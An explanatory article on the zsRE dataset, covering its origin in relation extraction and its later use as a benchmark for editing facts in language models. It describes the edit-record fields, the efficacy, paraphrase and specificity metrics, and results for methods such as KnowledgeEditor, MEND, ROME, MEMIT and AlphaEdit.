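# zsRE: a relation-extraction dataset used to test model editing

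## Where the data come from and what a test record contains

zsRE, short for Zero-Shot Relation Extraction, is a dataset of questions about people, places and works, each with a short factual answer. Omer Levy, Minjoon Seo, Eunsol Choi and Luke Zettlemoyer published it in 2017 to train programs that pull facts out of text. Since 2021 it has had a second career as one of the two standard tests of model editing, the practice of changing what a trained language model answers about a chosen fact, without retraining it and without disturbing its other answers. (CounterFact, a set of false statements released in 2022, is the other.)

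Language models store facts in their weights, and some of those facts are wrong or go out of date. Retraining a large model to fix a few of them costs too much. De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, give the example of a model that named "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia. They changed its weights so that it answered "Windhoek". Testing such an edit means checking whether the model gives the new answer (efficacy), whether it still does so when the question is rephrased (the paraphrase score), and whether its other answers stay the same (specificity). Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, illustrate specificity with an edit that makes a model say Michael Jordan plays baseball. The edit fails the check if the model then says the same of Kobe Bryant. Each zsRE test item, or edit record, contains material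 for all three checks: a question with its new answer, a rephrased question, and an unrelated question with its answer.

### A reading test built from Wikipedia

zsRE was originally built for relation extraction, not model editing. Relation extraction means filling a knowledge base with facts, such as educated_at(Turing, Princeton), from running text. Most extraction programs learned a fixed list of relations and could find no others. Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*, proposed replacing the relation with a question. The program receives a sentence and a question about an entity, and must return the words in the sentence that answer the question, or nothing if the sentence holds no answer. For example, given the sentence "Turing obtained his PhD from Princeton" and the question "Where did Turing study?", a program that returns "Princeton"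 has extracted the fact. A new relation then needs only a new question, such as "Which code did x break?" for deciphered(x, y), a relation too specialised for common knowledge bases. "Zero-shot" in the name refers to extracting relations that were absent from training.

The raw facts came from WikiReading, an earlier dataset that pairs each fact in the Wikidata knowledge base with the Wikipedia article on its subject. For each fact, Levy and colleagues took the first sentence of the article that contains both the subject and the answer. For Albert Einstein and the relation educated_at, this is a sentence about his PhD from the University of Zürich. The method takes little effort but is somewhat noisy, since a sentence can mention a person and a university without saying that the person studied there.

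Questions are expensive to collect, so the team collected them for each relation instead of each fact. A Mechanical Turk crowd worker saw four sentences expressing one relation, with the subject replaced by x and the answers underlined. The worker then wrote questions about x that had exactly the underlined words as their answers. Because each question had to fit all four sentences, it had to be somewhat precise. For the relation country(x, y), "Where is x?" could be answered with "North America" in a sentence about Mexico's capital, while "In which country is x?" could not. The templates for educated_at(x, y) include "Where did x graduate from?", "In which university did x study?" and "What is x's alma mater?" This process could yield 54 templates per relation, of which 40 were distinct on average.

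A second round of work removed these. Workers answered each question from fresh sentences or marked it unanswerable, and the team discarded templates that drew the right answer in fewer than six cases out of ten. Of 178 relations, 58 lost every template, which Levy and colleagues attributed to the noisy sentences and loose quality control. That left 120 relations and 1,192 templates, about ten per relation, at a cost of roughly $1,250. The team then inserted every matching subject into every template, producing over 30 million examples.

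The team also made over two million unanswerable examples by pairing a question with a sentence about the same subject but a different relation. For example, "Who is Angela Merkel married to?" is paired with a sentence about her being chancellor. Most of these examples are easy, but in a sample of 40, 14 sentences contained a wrong answer of the right type, such as Sarah Palin's name in a sentence paired with a question about John McCain's wife.

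To handle such cases Levy and colleagues adapted BiDAF, a neural reading program that scores every word of a sentence as a possible start and a possible end of the answer. BiDAF always returns something. They therefore added one trainable score to each list, which stands for "no answer". In a sentence of N words, the probability of an empty answer is the product of the two extra entries:

$$P(a=\varnothing)=p^{\text{start}}_{N+1}\,p^{\text{end}}_{N+1}$$

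The program returns nothing when this exceeds the probability of the best span of words.

"Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension" reports three experiments, scored by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of returned answers that are right) and recall (the share of available answers that the program finds). With new entities in the test set but familiar relations, F1 was 89–90% for most versions of the system. A version trained on only one question template per relation scored 75.8%, and an existing relation extractor scored 72.9%. With new question wordings, F1 was 83.1%, compared with 86.6% on the same test items with familiar wordings. So a program trained on some of the templates mostly handles the others, which matters because the dataset later supplied paraphrases.

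Extraction was hardest for relations that were not in the training data. To test this, Levy and colleagues trained on 84 relations, used 12 for development and tested on the remaining 24. The best F1 was 41.1%, which required trying three wordings of each question and keeping the answer with the highest confidence. A version given an arbitrary code for the relation instead of a question scored 4.3%. Zero-shot extraction was therefore possible but poor, and researchers in model editing did not need this part of the dataset.

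### From reading to remembering

The zsRE data went through an intermediate release, *KILT*, between the 30 million reading examples and the editing benchmark. In KILT, Petroni, Piktus and colleagues (2020) converted eleven datasets to one format and tied them all to a single snapshot of Wikipedia. They dropped zsRE's unanswerable examples because a system that can search all of Wikipedia should be able to answer every question. They merged all questions about the same subject and relation into one item, moved the question wordings to a separate field, and again split the relations into groups of 84, 12 and 24. They also removed 15% of the development items and 13% of the test items because the supporting sentence no longer had a close match in the snapshot. This left 147,909 training, 3,724 development and 4,966 test items. De Cao and colleagues give 147,909 and 3,724 as the size of the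 "original" zsRE, so they evidently mean the KILT version, which De Cao also worked on.

Merging cannot explain the whole drop from 30 million. At about ten wordings per fact, 30 million questions would come to some three million facts, roughly twenty times what KILT holds, so the KILT team probably started from a sample. A second paper points the same way. Chen Zhu and colleagues had already turned zsRE into a test of changing a model's knowledge in *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models* (2020), and their training set has 197,829 questions on 147,905 facts. That is four facts fewer than KILT's, close enough to suggest a common source file. (The paper that introduced the ROME editing method, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), credits De Cao and colleagues with the first use of zsRE for evaluating factual knowledge. Zhu's team was some months earlier.)

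De Cao and colleagues made the version that became standard. They removed the text, so the model sees only the question and must answer from its weights, which is known as closed-book question answering. They also re-split the data so that the same relations occur in training and validation, because they did not need to test zero-shot generalisation. The benchmark is therefore no longer zero-shot, despite its name. If each wording counts as a separate question, the new split has 244,173 training and 27,644 validation instances.

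Answering from memory is much harder than reading. De Cao and colleagues trained a 139-million-parameter version of BART on these questions, and it gave exactly the right answer 22.1% of the time. Petroni and colleagues had obtained lower scores from BART on the zero-shot split (3.0% on development items and 9.1% on test items). De Cao and colleagues attribute their higher score to the overlap in relations.

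zsRE was chosen over better-known question sets such as SQuAD and TriviaQA because people had written several wordings of its questions, and an edit should carry over from one wording to another. But only 30% of the items had a human paraphrase. This is consistent with the counts of about 272,000 questions on about 152,000 facts, which is fewer than two wordings per fact. The 2017 templates could have supplied ten.

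De Cao and colleagues used back-translation to reword the questions. They machine-translated each question into German and back into English, which produced 25 candidate rewordings per question. They kept only the candidates that the unedited model answered the same way as the original question.

This filter makes the paraphrase check easier because it removes rewordings that the model answered differently from the original question before the edit. Different answers are a good sign that the model does not connect the two questions, which is when an edit is most likely to miss the rewording. The filter also does not test meaning, so it keeps a garbled translation if the model happens to give the same answer. Such translations make the check harder. Every editing method that De Cao and colleagues tried scored higher on the human paraphrases than on the machine-made ones, and they suspected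 that some of the machine-made ones were not real paraphrases.

Later work used machine-made rephrasings and made little use of the human wordings that had been the reason for choosing zsRE. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the editing method MEND, used the split by De Cao and colleagues with back-translated rephrasings. The ROME paper then took its split from MEND.

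### One record, field by field

*PMET* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023), a paper on another editing method, includes one complete record, about the university Watts Humphrey attended.

| Field | Content | Role |
|---|---|---|
| subject | Watts Humphrey | The entity that the fact is about |
| src | What university did Watts Humphrey attend? | The question to edit, used for efficacy |
| pred | Trinity College | The model's answer before the edit |
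| alt | University of Michigan | A substitute answer |
| answers | Illinois Institute of Technology | The correct answer according to the dataset |
| rephrase | What university did Watts Humphrey take part in? | The reworded question, used for the paraphrase score |
| loc | who played desmond doss father in hacksaw ridge | The unrelated question, used for specificity |
| loc_ans | Hugo Weaving | Its answer |
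| cond | Trinity College, University of Michigan and the question, in one string | Input for an editor that needs all three |

The rephrased question is not good English, because people don't say that someone "takes part in" a university. The error seems to come from translating the question into German and back, since a single German verb can mean both attending an event and taking part in it. The filter does not remove all errors of this kind.

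The last field is left over from KnowledgeEditor, a method by De Cao and colleagues. KnowledgeEditor is a second network that predicts the weight change for an edit from a single text containing the old answer, the new answer and the question. Other kinds of methods don't need this field.

Unlike the rest of the printed record, the unrelated question comes from Natural Questions, a collection of real queries to Google's search engine. The tag "nq question" at its start marks this origin. De Cao and colleagues had measured specificity by comparing the model's answers to other questions in the validation data before and after the edit. Mitchell and colleagues instead attached a random question to each edit, drawn from whichever dataset the model had been trained on, zsRE or Natural Questions. One record in their paper changes the continent of Mount Andrews to South America, and its unrelated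 question is which fictional work Dennis Rickman belongs to (the answer is *EastEnders*).

A random question is a weak test of specificity because it will almost never share a subject or a relation with the edited fact. Suppose the edit in the Watts Humphrey record made the model name the University of Michigan as everyone's alma mater. The edit would still get a perfect specificity score on that record as long as the model connected Hugo Weaving with the film.

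### Two tasks under one name

The Watts Humphrey record contains three universities: the correct answer, the model's incorrect original answer, and an incorrect substitute. Experimenters can insert either the University of Michigan or the Illinois Institute of Technology, and published experiments have done both.

De Cao and colleagues inserted the substitutes. They wanted plausible ones, so that an edit about a head of state would put in another person and not a random string. They took them from the model itself by beam search, which keeps a shortlist of the most likely answers, and used everything on the list except the top entry. The substitutes are often false, but not always. The top entry was wrong nearly four times in five, so the correct answer must sometimes have been lower on the list.

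Mitchell and colleagues also took their targets from BART's top-ranked guesses, and say that a target need not be correct. In their example, the edit changes Ursula K. Le Guin's birthplace from Berkeley to Addis Ababa, which they argue is still a fair test of whether a method can change a person's birthplace. They write that people filtered the guesses so that each target had the right type. De Cao and colleagues describe no such step, and warn that their targets are likely, but not certain, to have the right type.

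Meng and colleagues used the correct answers as targets when they tested their editing method, MEMIT. They inserted 10,000 real-world facts from zsRE to test whether MEMIT could add true information, and used CounterFact to test the insertion of false statements. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) also uses the correct answer as its target and calls this a natural and realistic task.

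Success rates for the two kinds of target, correct answers and substitutes, are not comparable, even when both are reported as "zsRE". When the targets are correct answers, the score includes answers the model already knew. GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, scored 26.4% on efficacy in the MEMIT experiments before any editing. When the targets are substitutes supplied by a BART model, that model's top answer before editing always differs from the target, so an edit has to displace it. But the target was already among BART's candidate answers, so a small change may be enough. This may not be true when someone uses BART's guesses to edit another model.

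The two are easily mixed up, as in the PMET paper. Li and colleagues write that the goal in the Watts Humphrey record is to change Trinity College to the University of Michigan, which is the false answer. But they also say that they use the same data as the MEMIT paper, and their scores for unedited GPT-J and for MEMIT are identical to that paper's, which come from the task with correct answers. Most likely they inserted correct answers too and described the record wrongly. If their description is right, their results table compares PMET on the task with false answers to other methods on the task with correct ones.

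## Single-edit experiments: how success is scored and what was found

The first model-editing experiments on zsRE changed one fact at a time. The experimenter edits a model to give a new answer to the question in one record, scores the model on that record, and restores the original weights before the next one. A test on 10,000 records therefore produces 10,000 edited models, and the published score is the average of their scores. Because each model contains only one edit, the edits cannot interfere with each other, whereas they can in later experiments that insert thousands of facts. The main single-edit results date from 2021 and 2022 and come from models that are small by today's standards.

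### What counts as success

De Cao and colleagues measured four things. Success rate and equivalence accuracy are their names for efficacy and the paraphrase score. Retain accuracy, their version of specificity, is the share of other questions that the model answers as it did before the edit, whether or not that answer is correct. Performance deterioration is the relative loss of correct answers on test data:

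$$1-\frac{\text{accuracy after the edit}}{\text{accuracy before the edit}}$$

Retain accuracy and performance deterioration can differ a lot, because an edit that replaces one wrong answer with another lowers retain accuracy without making the model less accurate. De Cao and colleagues argued that such changes still matter in a deployed model, because its operators may have analysed and tested its predictions extensively.

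In the MEND experiments, Mitchell and colleagues merged the success rate and equivalence accuracy into one number, edit success. It is the average accuracy on the edited question and its rewordings:

$$\text{ES}=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim N(x_e)\cup\{x_e\}}\;\mathbb{1}\Big\{\arg\max_y\, p_{\theta_e}(y\mid x')=y_e\Big\}$$

Here $x_e$ is the edited question, $N(x_e)$ the set of its rewordings, $y_e$ the new answer and $\theta_e$ the weights after the edit. The average doesn't show whether a method failed on the exact wording or on the rewordings. With one rewording per question, a method that always succeeds on the exact wording and never on the rewording gets 0.5, as does one that succeeds on half of each. Drawdown measures damage elsewhere as the drop in accuracy on other questions, where zero is best.

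*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the paper that introduced ROME, also reports the two separately, as efficacy and paraphrase. Its third measure, specificity, is the edited model's accuracy on the unrelated question. Answers are compared with the correct answer rather than the model's earlier one, so an unedited model does not start at 100. GPT-2 XL, the model in the main ROME experiments, had a specificity of 24.2 before any edit, and a harmless edit should not change that score.

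An edited model can score higher than the unedited one on this measure if the edit happens to correct wrong answers. *EngramEdit* (2026) counts such cases on 11,379 unrelated questions after 2,000 edits. Four of the seven methods scored higher than the unedited model because they corrected more wrong answers than they introduced.

Both definitions remain in use. *Beyond Local Edits* (2026) and *KLOD* (2026) define specificity as keeping the original predictions, which is close to De Cao's retain accuracy. The choice of definition greatly affects the scores. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026), one unedited model scores 24.9 when measured against correct answers and 100 when measured against its own earlier predictions.

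### Credit for each token

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and most answers in zsRE are several tokens long. De Cao and colleagues obtained whole answers through beam search. Later work on GPT-style models usually gives credit token by token. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* has the formula in full, which in slightly simplified notation is

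$$\text{Efficacy}=\mathbb{E}_i\left[\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\mathbb{1}\Big\{y_{i,t}=\arg\max_{y}P\big(y\mid x_i,\,y_{i,1},\dots,y_{i,t-1}\big)\Big\}\right]$$

where $x_i$ is the question in record $i$ and $y_{i,1},\dots,y_{i,T_i}$ are the tokens of the target answer. At each position the model sees the question and the correct earlier tokens, and earns credit if its most likely next token matches the target. Supplying the correct earlier tokens, whatever the model would have written itself, is called teacher forcing. The paraphrase score uses the same formula with the reworded question in place of $x_i$, and specificity uses the unrelated question and its answer.

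Many papers print a shorter formula that doesn't mention tokens. In the MEMIT paper, for example, Meng and colleagues define efficacy as the share of edits for which the target is the model's top choice, which sounds like all-or-nothing scoring. But their score for unedited GPT-J, 26.4, is identical to the one in *Joint Knowledge Editing*, so the two papers almost certainly used the same calculation. They also say they kept their measures consistent with the ROME paper's. EasyEdit, a widely used software library for model editing, works the same way. According to ZJUNLP's *Evaluate*, a page of its documentation, the code finds the most likely token at each position and averages the matches.

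Suppose the target is "University of Michigan", each word is one token, and the edit has partly worked. On its own, the model would generate "University of Chicago".

| Part of the target that the model sees | Its most likely next token | Target token | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | University | University | 1 |
| University | of | of | 1 |
| University of | Chicago | Michigan | 0 |

The answer is wrong, but it scores two thirds. Even a model that would have written "Trinity College" probably scores one third, because it misses the first token but is then given "University" and is likely to predict "of".

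This helps to explain why GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, scored 22.2 on efficacy before anyone had edited it. The targets in that experiment were correct answers, such as 1958 for the year in which the Panzer 58 was commissioned. The model earned full credit for the facts it already knew, and partial credit for the predictable parts of answers it did not know. The average does not separate the two. (The similarity to BART's 22.1% is a coincidence, since BART had to match the entire answer.)

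The starting score also depends on the model. It was 18.8 for GPT-2 Medium, 20.6 for GPT-2 Large and 43.6 for LLaMA-7B. An efficacy of 60 after editing would be a much larger gain for GPT-2 XL than for LLaMA-7B.

### KnowledgeEditor: protecting the other answers

The obvious way to edit a model is to fine-tune it on the new fact. Fine-tuning computes the gradient, which is how much the loss changes with each weight. The loss is higher when the model assigns the new answer a lower probability. Fine-tuning then adjusts the weights step by step to lower the loss, without any constraint to preserve the model's other answers.

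KnowledgeEditor, the network that De Cao and colleagues trained to predict weight changes, is an example of a hypernetwork editor. For each weight matrix $W$ it produces four vectors $\alpha,\beta,\gamma,\delta$ and a number $\eta$. The change to the matrix is

$$\Delta W=\sigma(\eta)\left(\hat\alpha\odot\nabla_W\mathcal{L}+\hat\beta\right),\qquad \hat\alpha=\text{softmax}(\alpha)\,\gamma^\top,\quad \hat\beta=\text{softmax}(\beta)\,\delta^\top$$

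The matrix $\hat\alpha$ rescales the gradient entry by entry, and $\hat\beta$ shifts the result. The factor $\sigma(\eta)$ lies between 0 and 1 and can leave a weight matrix almost unchanged. The network builds each large matrix from two vectors, which keeps its size to 67 million parameters, about half as many as BART.

During training, the editor has to make the new answer likely while keeping the model's predictions on other questions close to the original ones. De Cao and colleagues measured closeness by KL divergence, which is a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. They set a limit on this divergence and multiplied the limit by 0.8 whenever more than 90% of the edits succeeded.

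The table gives their results on BART, in per cent. Equivalence accuracy is for the machine-made rewordings.

| Method | Success rate | Retain accuracy | Equivalence accuracy | Performance deterioration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, all layers | 100.0 | 67.55 | 97.77 | 4.50 |
| Fine-tuning, first layer only | 98.68 | 91.43 | 89.86 | 0.41 |
| KnowledgeEditor | 94.65 | 98.73 | 86.50 | 0.11 |
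| KnowledgeEditor, repeated updates | 99.23 | 97.79 | 89.51 | 0.50 |
| KnowledgeEditor, repeated updates, trained on rewordings | 99.55 | 97.68 | 93.46 | 0.95 |
| KnowledgeEditor, limit on weight change instead of KL | 99.10 | 46.66 | 97.16 | 9.22 |

Fine-tuning all layers succeeded every time, but it changed almost a third of the model's other answers. Performance deterioration alone understates this side effect, because accuracy fell by only 4.5% of its original value, or about one percentage point. Presumably, most of the changed answers were already wrong.

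KnowledgeEditor kept 98.73% of the other answers but had a lower success rate than fine-tuning. The comparison of success rates is slightly unfair to it, since fine-tuning could take up to 100 steps and stopped only when the answer had changed, while KnowledgeEditor made a single update. Repeating the update raised its success rate to 99.23% but lowered its retain accuracy by about one point.

The KL limit matters a great deal for preserving other answers. When De Cao and colleagues limited the size of the weight change instead (last row), the editor preserved fewer than half of them, so a small change in weights can apparently alter many outputs.

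Which method is best depends on how the four measures are weighted, and there is no agreed way to weight them. De Cao and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of weights. The version of KnowledgeEditor with repeated updates and training on rewordings scored higher than its competitors under about 88% of them.

### MEND: larger models

Mitchell and colleagues designed MEND for models with billions of parameters. A weight matrix with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns has 100 million entries, and a network that took in the whole gradient and returned a better one would be impossibly large. But for a single token the gradient has a simple form. It is the product $\delta u^\top$ of two vectors, where $u$ is the input to the layer and $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. (A matrix of this form has rank one.) MEND's network therefore needs to read only 20,000 numbers.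 It returns altered vectors $\tilde u$ and $\tilde\delta$, and the edited matrix is

$$\tilde W=W-\alpha\sum_j\tilde\delta_j\,\tilde u_j^\top$$

where the sum runs over the tokens and $\alpha$ is a learned step size. At the start of training the network returns its input unchanged, so it begins from something close to ordinary fine-tuning. Training then rewards it when the edited model gives the new answer to a reworded question, and penalises it when predictions on an unrelated question change.

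The largest models in the experiment were two T5 models trained to answer Natural Questions. On T5-XL, with 2.8 billion parameters, edit success was 0.88 for MEND, 0.58 for fine-tuning and 0.03 for KnowledgeEditor. On T5-XXL, with 11 billion, the scores were 0.89, 0.87 and 0.04, so MEND's lead over fine-tuning was 0.30 on the smaller model but only 0.02 on the larger one.

Drawdown was about 0.001 or less for every method. Mitchell and colleagues suspected that this made the editors look better than they were. The T5 models may not have been fully trained on question answering, in which case each edit also gave them a little extra training on the task.

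They gave several reasons for KnowledgeEditor's weakness. It has to translate text directly into weight changes, and its network does not take the gradient as an input, although the gradient shows which weights matter most. Its scaling and shift are also rank-one matrices regardless of the text's length, while MEND adds up one such matrix per token. They linked this last limitation to KnowledgeEditor's failure on a different task with longer targets. It cannot fully explain the zsRE results, because KnowledgeEditor handled the same kind of question well on a small model.

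Most methods did well on that small model, BART. Editable Neural Networks, an earlier method that trains the model itself to be easy to edit, scored 0.99. KnowledgeEditor and MEND scored 0.98, and fine-tuning 0.96. Fine-tuning with a KL penalty scored lowest, at 0.89. KnowledgeEditor's 0.98 is higher than both its success rate and its equivalence accuracy in De Cao's single-update experiments on the same BART model, so scores from different papers are not directly comparable, even for the same method, model and dataset.

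Mitchell and colleagues also tested a cache, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. It stores the new answer together with the model's internal representation of the edited question, averaged over its tokens. When a later question has a representation close enough to the stored one, the system returns the stored answer. The cache scored above 0.99 on zsRE, with the same drawdown as MEND, so recognising a similar question was enough for a nearly perfect score. The results were sensitive to the allowed distance between representations. Halving it cut edit success to 0.70, and doubling it raised drawdown to 0.220. On a harder version of zsRE, the cache scored 0.32, compared with 0.66 for MEND.

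### ROME: writing a fact into one layer

Unlike KnowledgeEditor and MEND, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) needs no training on example edits. It grew out of an attempt to find where GPT-2 XL stores facts. The researchers added noise to the subject's name in the model's input so that the model no longer answered correctly, then restored its internal states one at a time to see which brought the answer back. An important group of these states was in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, and depended on the MLPs, the transformer blocks that process each token separately.

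ROME treats the second weight matrix $W$ of one MLP as a memory that turns a key, which stands for the subject, into a value, which carries facts about it. The edit has three steps:

1. Find the key $k_*$. ROME runs the subject's name through the model after various short random texts, and averages the MLP's activations at the last token of the name.
2. Find the value $v_*$. An optimiser searches for a vector that makes the model give the new answer. A penalty discourages changes in how the model continues "[subject] is a", so that the subject remains the same kind of thing.
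3. Insert the pair with a closed-form update:

$$\hat W=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top,\qquad \Lambda=\frac{v_*-Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ cancels the denominator and leaves $Wk_*+(v_*-Wk_*)=v_*$, which confirms that the edit works. Of the many matrices that send $k_*$ to $v_*$, $\hat W$ minimises the squared error on the pairs already in the memory. The matrix $C$ summarises the existing keys and is estimated from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text. Its inverse reduces the change along directions that ordinary text uses heavily.

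In GPT-2 XL, the edit goes into layer 18 and takes about two seconds. KnowledgeEditor and MEND take about a tenth of a second per edit, but they first require hours or days of training.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* reports these results for GPT-2 XL on 10,000 zsRE records:

| Editor | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 21.3 | 24.2 |
| Fine-tuning, one layer | 99.6 | 82.1 | 23.2 |
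| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight change | 92.3 | 47.2 | 23.4 |
| KnowledgeEditor | 65.5 | 61.4 | 24.9 |
| KnowledgeEditor, trained on zsRE | 92.4 | 90.0 | 23.8 |
| MEND | 75.9 | 65.3 | 24.1 |
| MEND, trained on zsRE | 99.4 | 99.3 | 24.1 |
| ROME | 99.8 | 88.1 | 24.2 |

ROME had the highest efficacy, but MEND trained on zsRE was 11 points ahead on paraphrases. Much of that lead probably comes from the training data. The standard version of MEND was trained on Wikipedia passages and scored only 65.3 on paraphrases. The retrained version was trained on 10,000 zsRE records, with reworded questions from the same source as those in the test. ROME used no rewordings. MEND looks better in the table for someone who has a large set of similar edits to train on. Without such a set, it is fairer to compare ROME with standard MEND, which it beats easily.

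The paraphrase scores also show a weakness that doesn't appear in the efficacy scores. Fine-tuning with a limit on weight change scored 92.3 on the exact question but 47.2 on the reworded one, so the model had often learned to answer only the original wording. Specificity barely varies because of how the unrelated questions were chosen.

On GPT-2 Large, ROME had higher efficacy than fine-tuning with a limit on weight change (99.6 against 98.3), but on GPT-2 Medium its efficacy was slightly lower (96.6 against 97.2).

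Single-edit tests on zsRE can establish that an edit takes hold and survives rewording, and they separate weak editors from strong ones. They do not check whether the model can use the new fact. In an example from Mitchell and colleagues, a model that has learned that Boris Johnson is the British prime minister may or may not infer that he is not a private citizen. Scores were also close to the maximum by 2022. On GPT-2 XL, ROME, plain fine-tuning and a version of MEND trained on zsRE were within 0.4 points of each other on efficacy, which left almost no room to measure an improvement.

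## Experiments with thousands of edits

A model in regular use would need many corrections to the same weights. Researchers simulate this with batch editing, which inserts many facts in one update, and sequential editing, which inserts facts one at a time or in successive batches without restoring the original weights in between. With either method, edits can interfere with each other and together damage the model so badly that it no longer produces coherent text. In sequential editing, later edits can also undo earlier ones, a problem known as forgetting.

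### Many facts in one update

Mitchell and colleagues tried small batches on BART. MEND works out a weight change for each fact on its own and adds the changes together, so none of them allows for the rest. They trained both MEND and Editable Neural Networks for each batch size, but edit success still fell as the batches grew:

| Edits in the batch | MEND | Editable Neural Networks |
|---|---|---|
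| 1 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 25 | 0.89 | 0.35 |
| 75 | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| 125 | 0.67 | 0.11 |

The paper reports 96% for MEND with 25 edits in its text but 0.89 in its table. MEND's drawdown never rose above 0.012, so the edits in a batch mostly interfered with each other and had little effect on other answers.

MEMIT, the method that Meng and colleagues designed for mass editing, calculates one change for all the facts together. Like ROME, it treats a weight matrix as a memory of keys and values. Let the columns of $K_0$ and $M_0$ be the existing keys and values, and those of $K_1$ and $M_1$ the new ones. Meng and colleagues assume that the original matrix $W_0$ is the least-squares fit to the existing pairs, which means that $W_0K_0K_0^\top=M_0K_0^\top$. The edited matrix should be the best fit to old and new pairs together:

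$$(W_0+\Delta)(K_0K_0^\top+K_1K_1^\top)=M_0K_0^\top+M_1K_1^\top$$

Subtracting the condition on $W_0$ and solving for $\Delta$ gives the update:

$$\Delta=RK_1^\top\,(C_0+K_1K_1^\top)^{-1},\qquad R=M_1-W_0K_1,\qquad C_0=K_0K_0^\top$$

$R$ is the error that the old weights make on the new facts. MEMIT estimates $C_0$ from a sample of text, as ROME does, and multiplies it by a constant, typically 15,000. A larger constant preserves the old pairs better but writes the new ones more weakly.

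MEMIT also spreads the edits over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). For each fact, it first finds a state at layer 8 that would make the model give the new answer. It then edits the layers in order, with layer 3 supplying a sixth of the required change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. After editing each layer, it recomputes the activations, because changing one layer alters the input to the next.

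ROME forces the new value into the weights exactly, but for a single fact with key $k$, MEMIT's update to one layer achieves only a fraction $\rho/(1+\rho)$ of the planned change, where $\rho=k^\top C_0^{-1}k$. Liu, Gao and Wu (2026) derived this fraction in *MetaKE* and measured $\rho$ for 500 edits. On zsRE, the 95th percentile of $\rho$ was up to 48.9 times the 5th, compared with four or five times on CounterFact. MEMIT therefore achieves much more of the planned change for some zsRE facts than for others.

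Meng and colleagues inserted 10,000 correct zsRE answers into GPT-J. The last column is the harmonic mean of the other three, calculated from the rounded scores.

| Editor | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Specificity | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4 | 25.8 | 27.0 | 26.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 69.6 | 64.8 | 24.1 | 42.1 |
| MEND | 19.4 | 18.6 | 22.4 | 20.0 |
| ROME, one fact at a time | 21.0 | 19.6 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
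| MEMIT | 96.7 | 89.7 | 26.6 | 50.8 |

MEMIT's 50.8 looks mediocre on a scale of 100, but the scale effectively stops much lower, because unedited GPT-J has a specificity of only 27.0. A perfect edit that left the unrelated answers alone would score

$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{100}+\frac{1}{100}+\frac{1}{27.0}}\approx 52.6$$

MEMIT came within two points of that. Only accidental corrections of unrelated answers could push a score higher.

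MEND and ROME left GPT-J worse at the edited questions than before editing. Plain fine-tuning beat both, which Meng and colleagues attribute to applying its objective only once. zsRE does not test free text, so it makes fine-tuning look better than it is. On 10,000 CounterFact edits, fine-tuning had an efficacy of 99.4, but a measure of variety in the model's writing fell from 622.4 to 293.9, a sign of heavy repetition. With MEMIT, the measure fell only to 619.9.

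### One update after another

Cai and Cao (2024), in *O-Edit*, compare sequential editing to adding floors to an existing building, where each addition puts the whole at risk. MEMIT's formula shows one source of the trouble. $C_0$ stands for what the model knew before any editing. When a second batch arrives, nothing in the formula protects the first. The remedy is to add the keys of the first batch to the protected set:

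$$\Delta_2=R_2K_2^\top\,(C_0+K_1K_1^\top+K_2K_2^\top)^{-1},\qquad R_2=M_2-W_1K_2$$

where $W_1$ is the matrix after the first batch. If the keys and target values stay fixed, two updates of this kind give exactly the same weights as one large batch. In a real model they don't quite stay fixed, since earlier edits alter the states from which later keys come. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) compares editors over 10,000 sequential zsRE edits on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3. Versions that take earlier edits into account consistently beat those that ignore them, and a version designed to be equivalent to batch editing lasted longest.

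Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, tracked the decline edit by edit. They used CounterFact, partly because edits made in zsRE's question format often failed to carry over to ordinary sentences. At first, ROME's new edits to GPT-J succeeded almost every time, while the model slowly lost earlier edits and got worse at unrelated tasks. Then a single edit caused the model to lose nearly all the inserted facts, fail the other tasks and become impossible to edit further. This happened after 100 to 1,000 edits, depending on the sample.

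The ROME edits that made a model collapse were harmful on their own. When Gupta and colleagues applied one of them to a fresh model, it ruined that model too, and it moved the weights about 400 times as far as a normal edit. The model they edited with MEMIT, also one fact at a time, lasted for about 1,400 edits before it suddenly collapsed. The last edit before the collapse did not ruin a fresh model, so the damage must have built up over many edits.

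MEMIT's scores on zsRE fit this account. On GPT-J, its efficacy was 96.7 for 10,000 facts edited in one batch. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, it was 96.85 for 2,000 facts in 20 batches. *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.00 for 20,000 facts in 200 batches. Unedited GPT-J scores about 27, so the edited model had lost even the answers it got right before editing.

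### Editors built for long sequences

Researchers have tried several ways to avoid the collapse. GRACE (2023) leaves the original weights unchanged, stores the edits in a cache attached to one layer, and retrieves them when a matching question arrives. WISE (2024) keeps edits in a side memory and uses a router to choose between that and the main memory.

AlphaEdit (2025) keeps MEMIT's general approach but multiplies every change by a projection matrix $P$ chosen so that $PK_0=0$, where $K_0$ contains the protected keys. The outputs for those keys therefore stay the same, since $(W+\Delta P)K_0=WK_0$. A further term penalises changes to the outputs for earlier edits.

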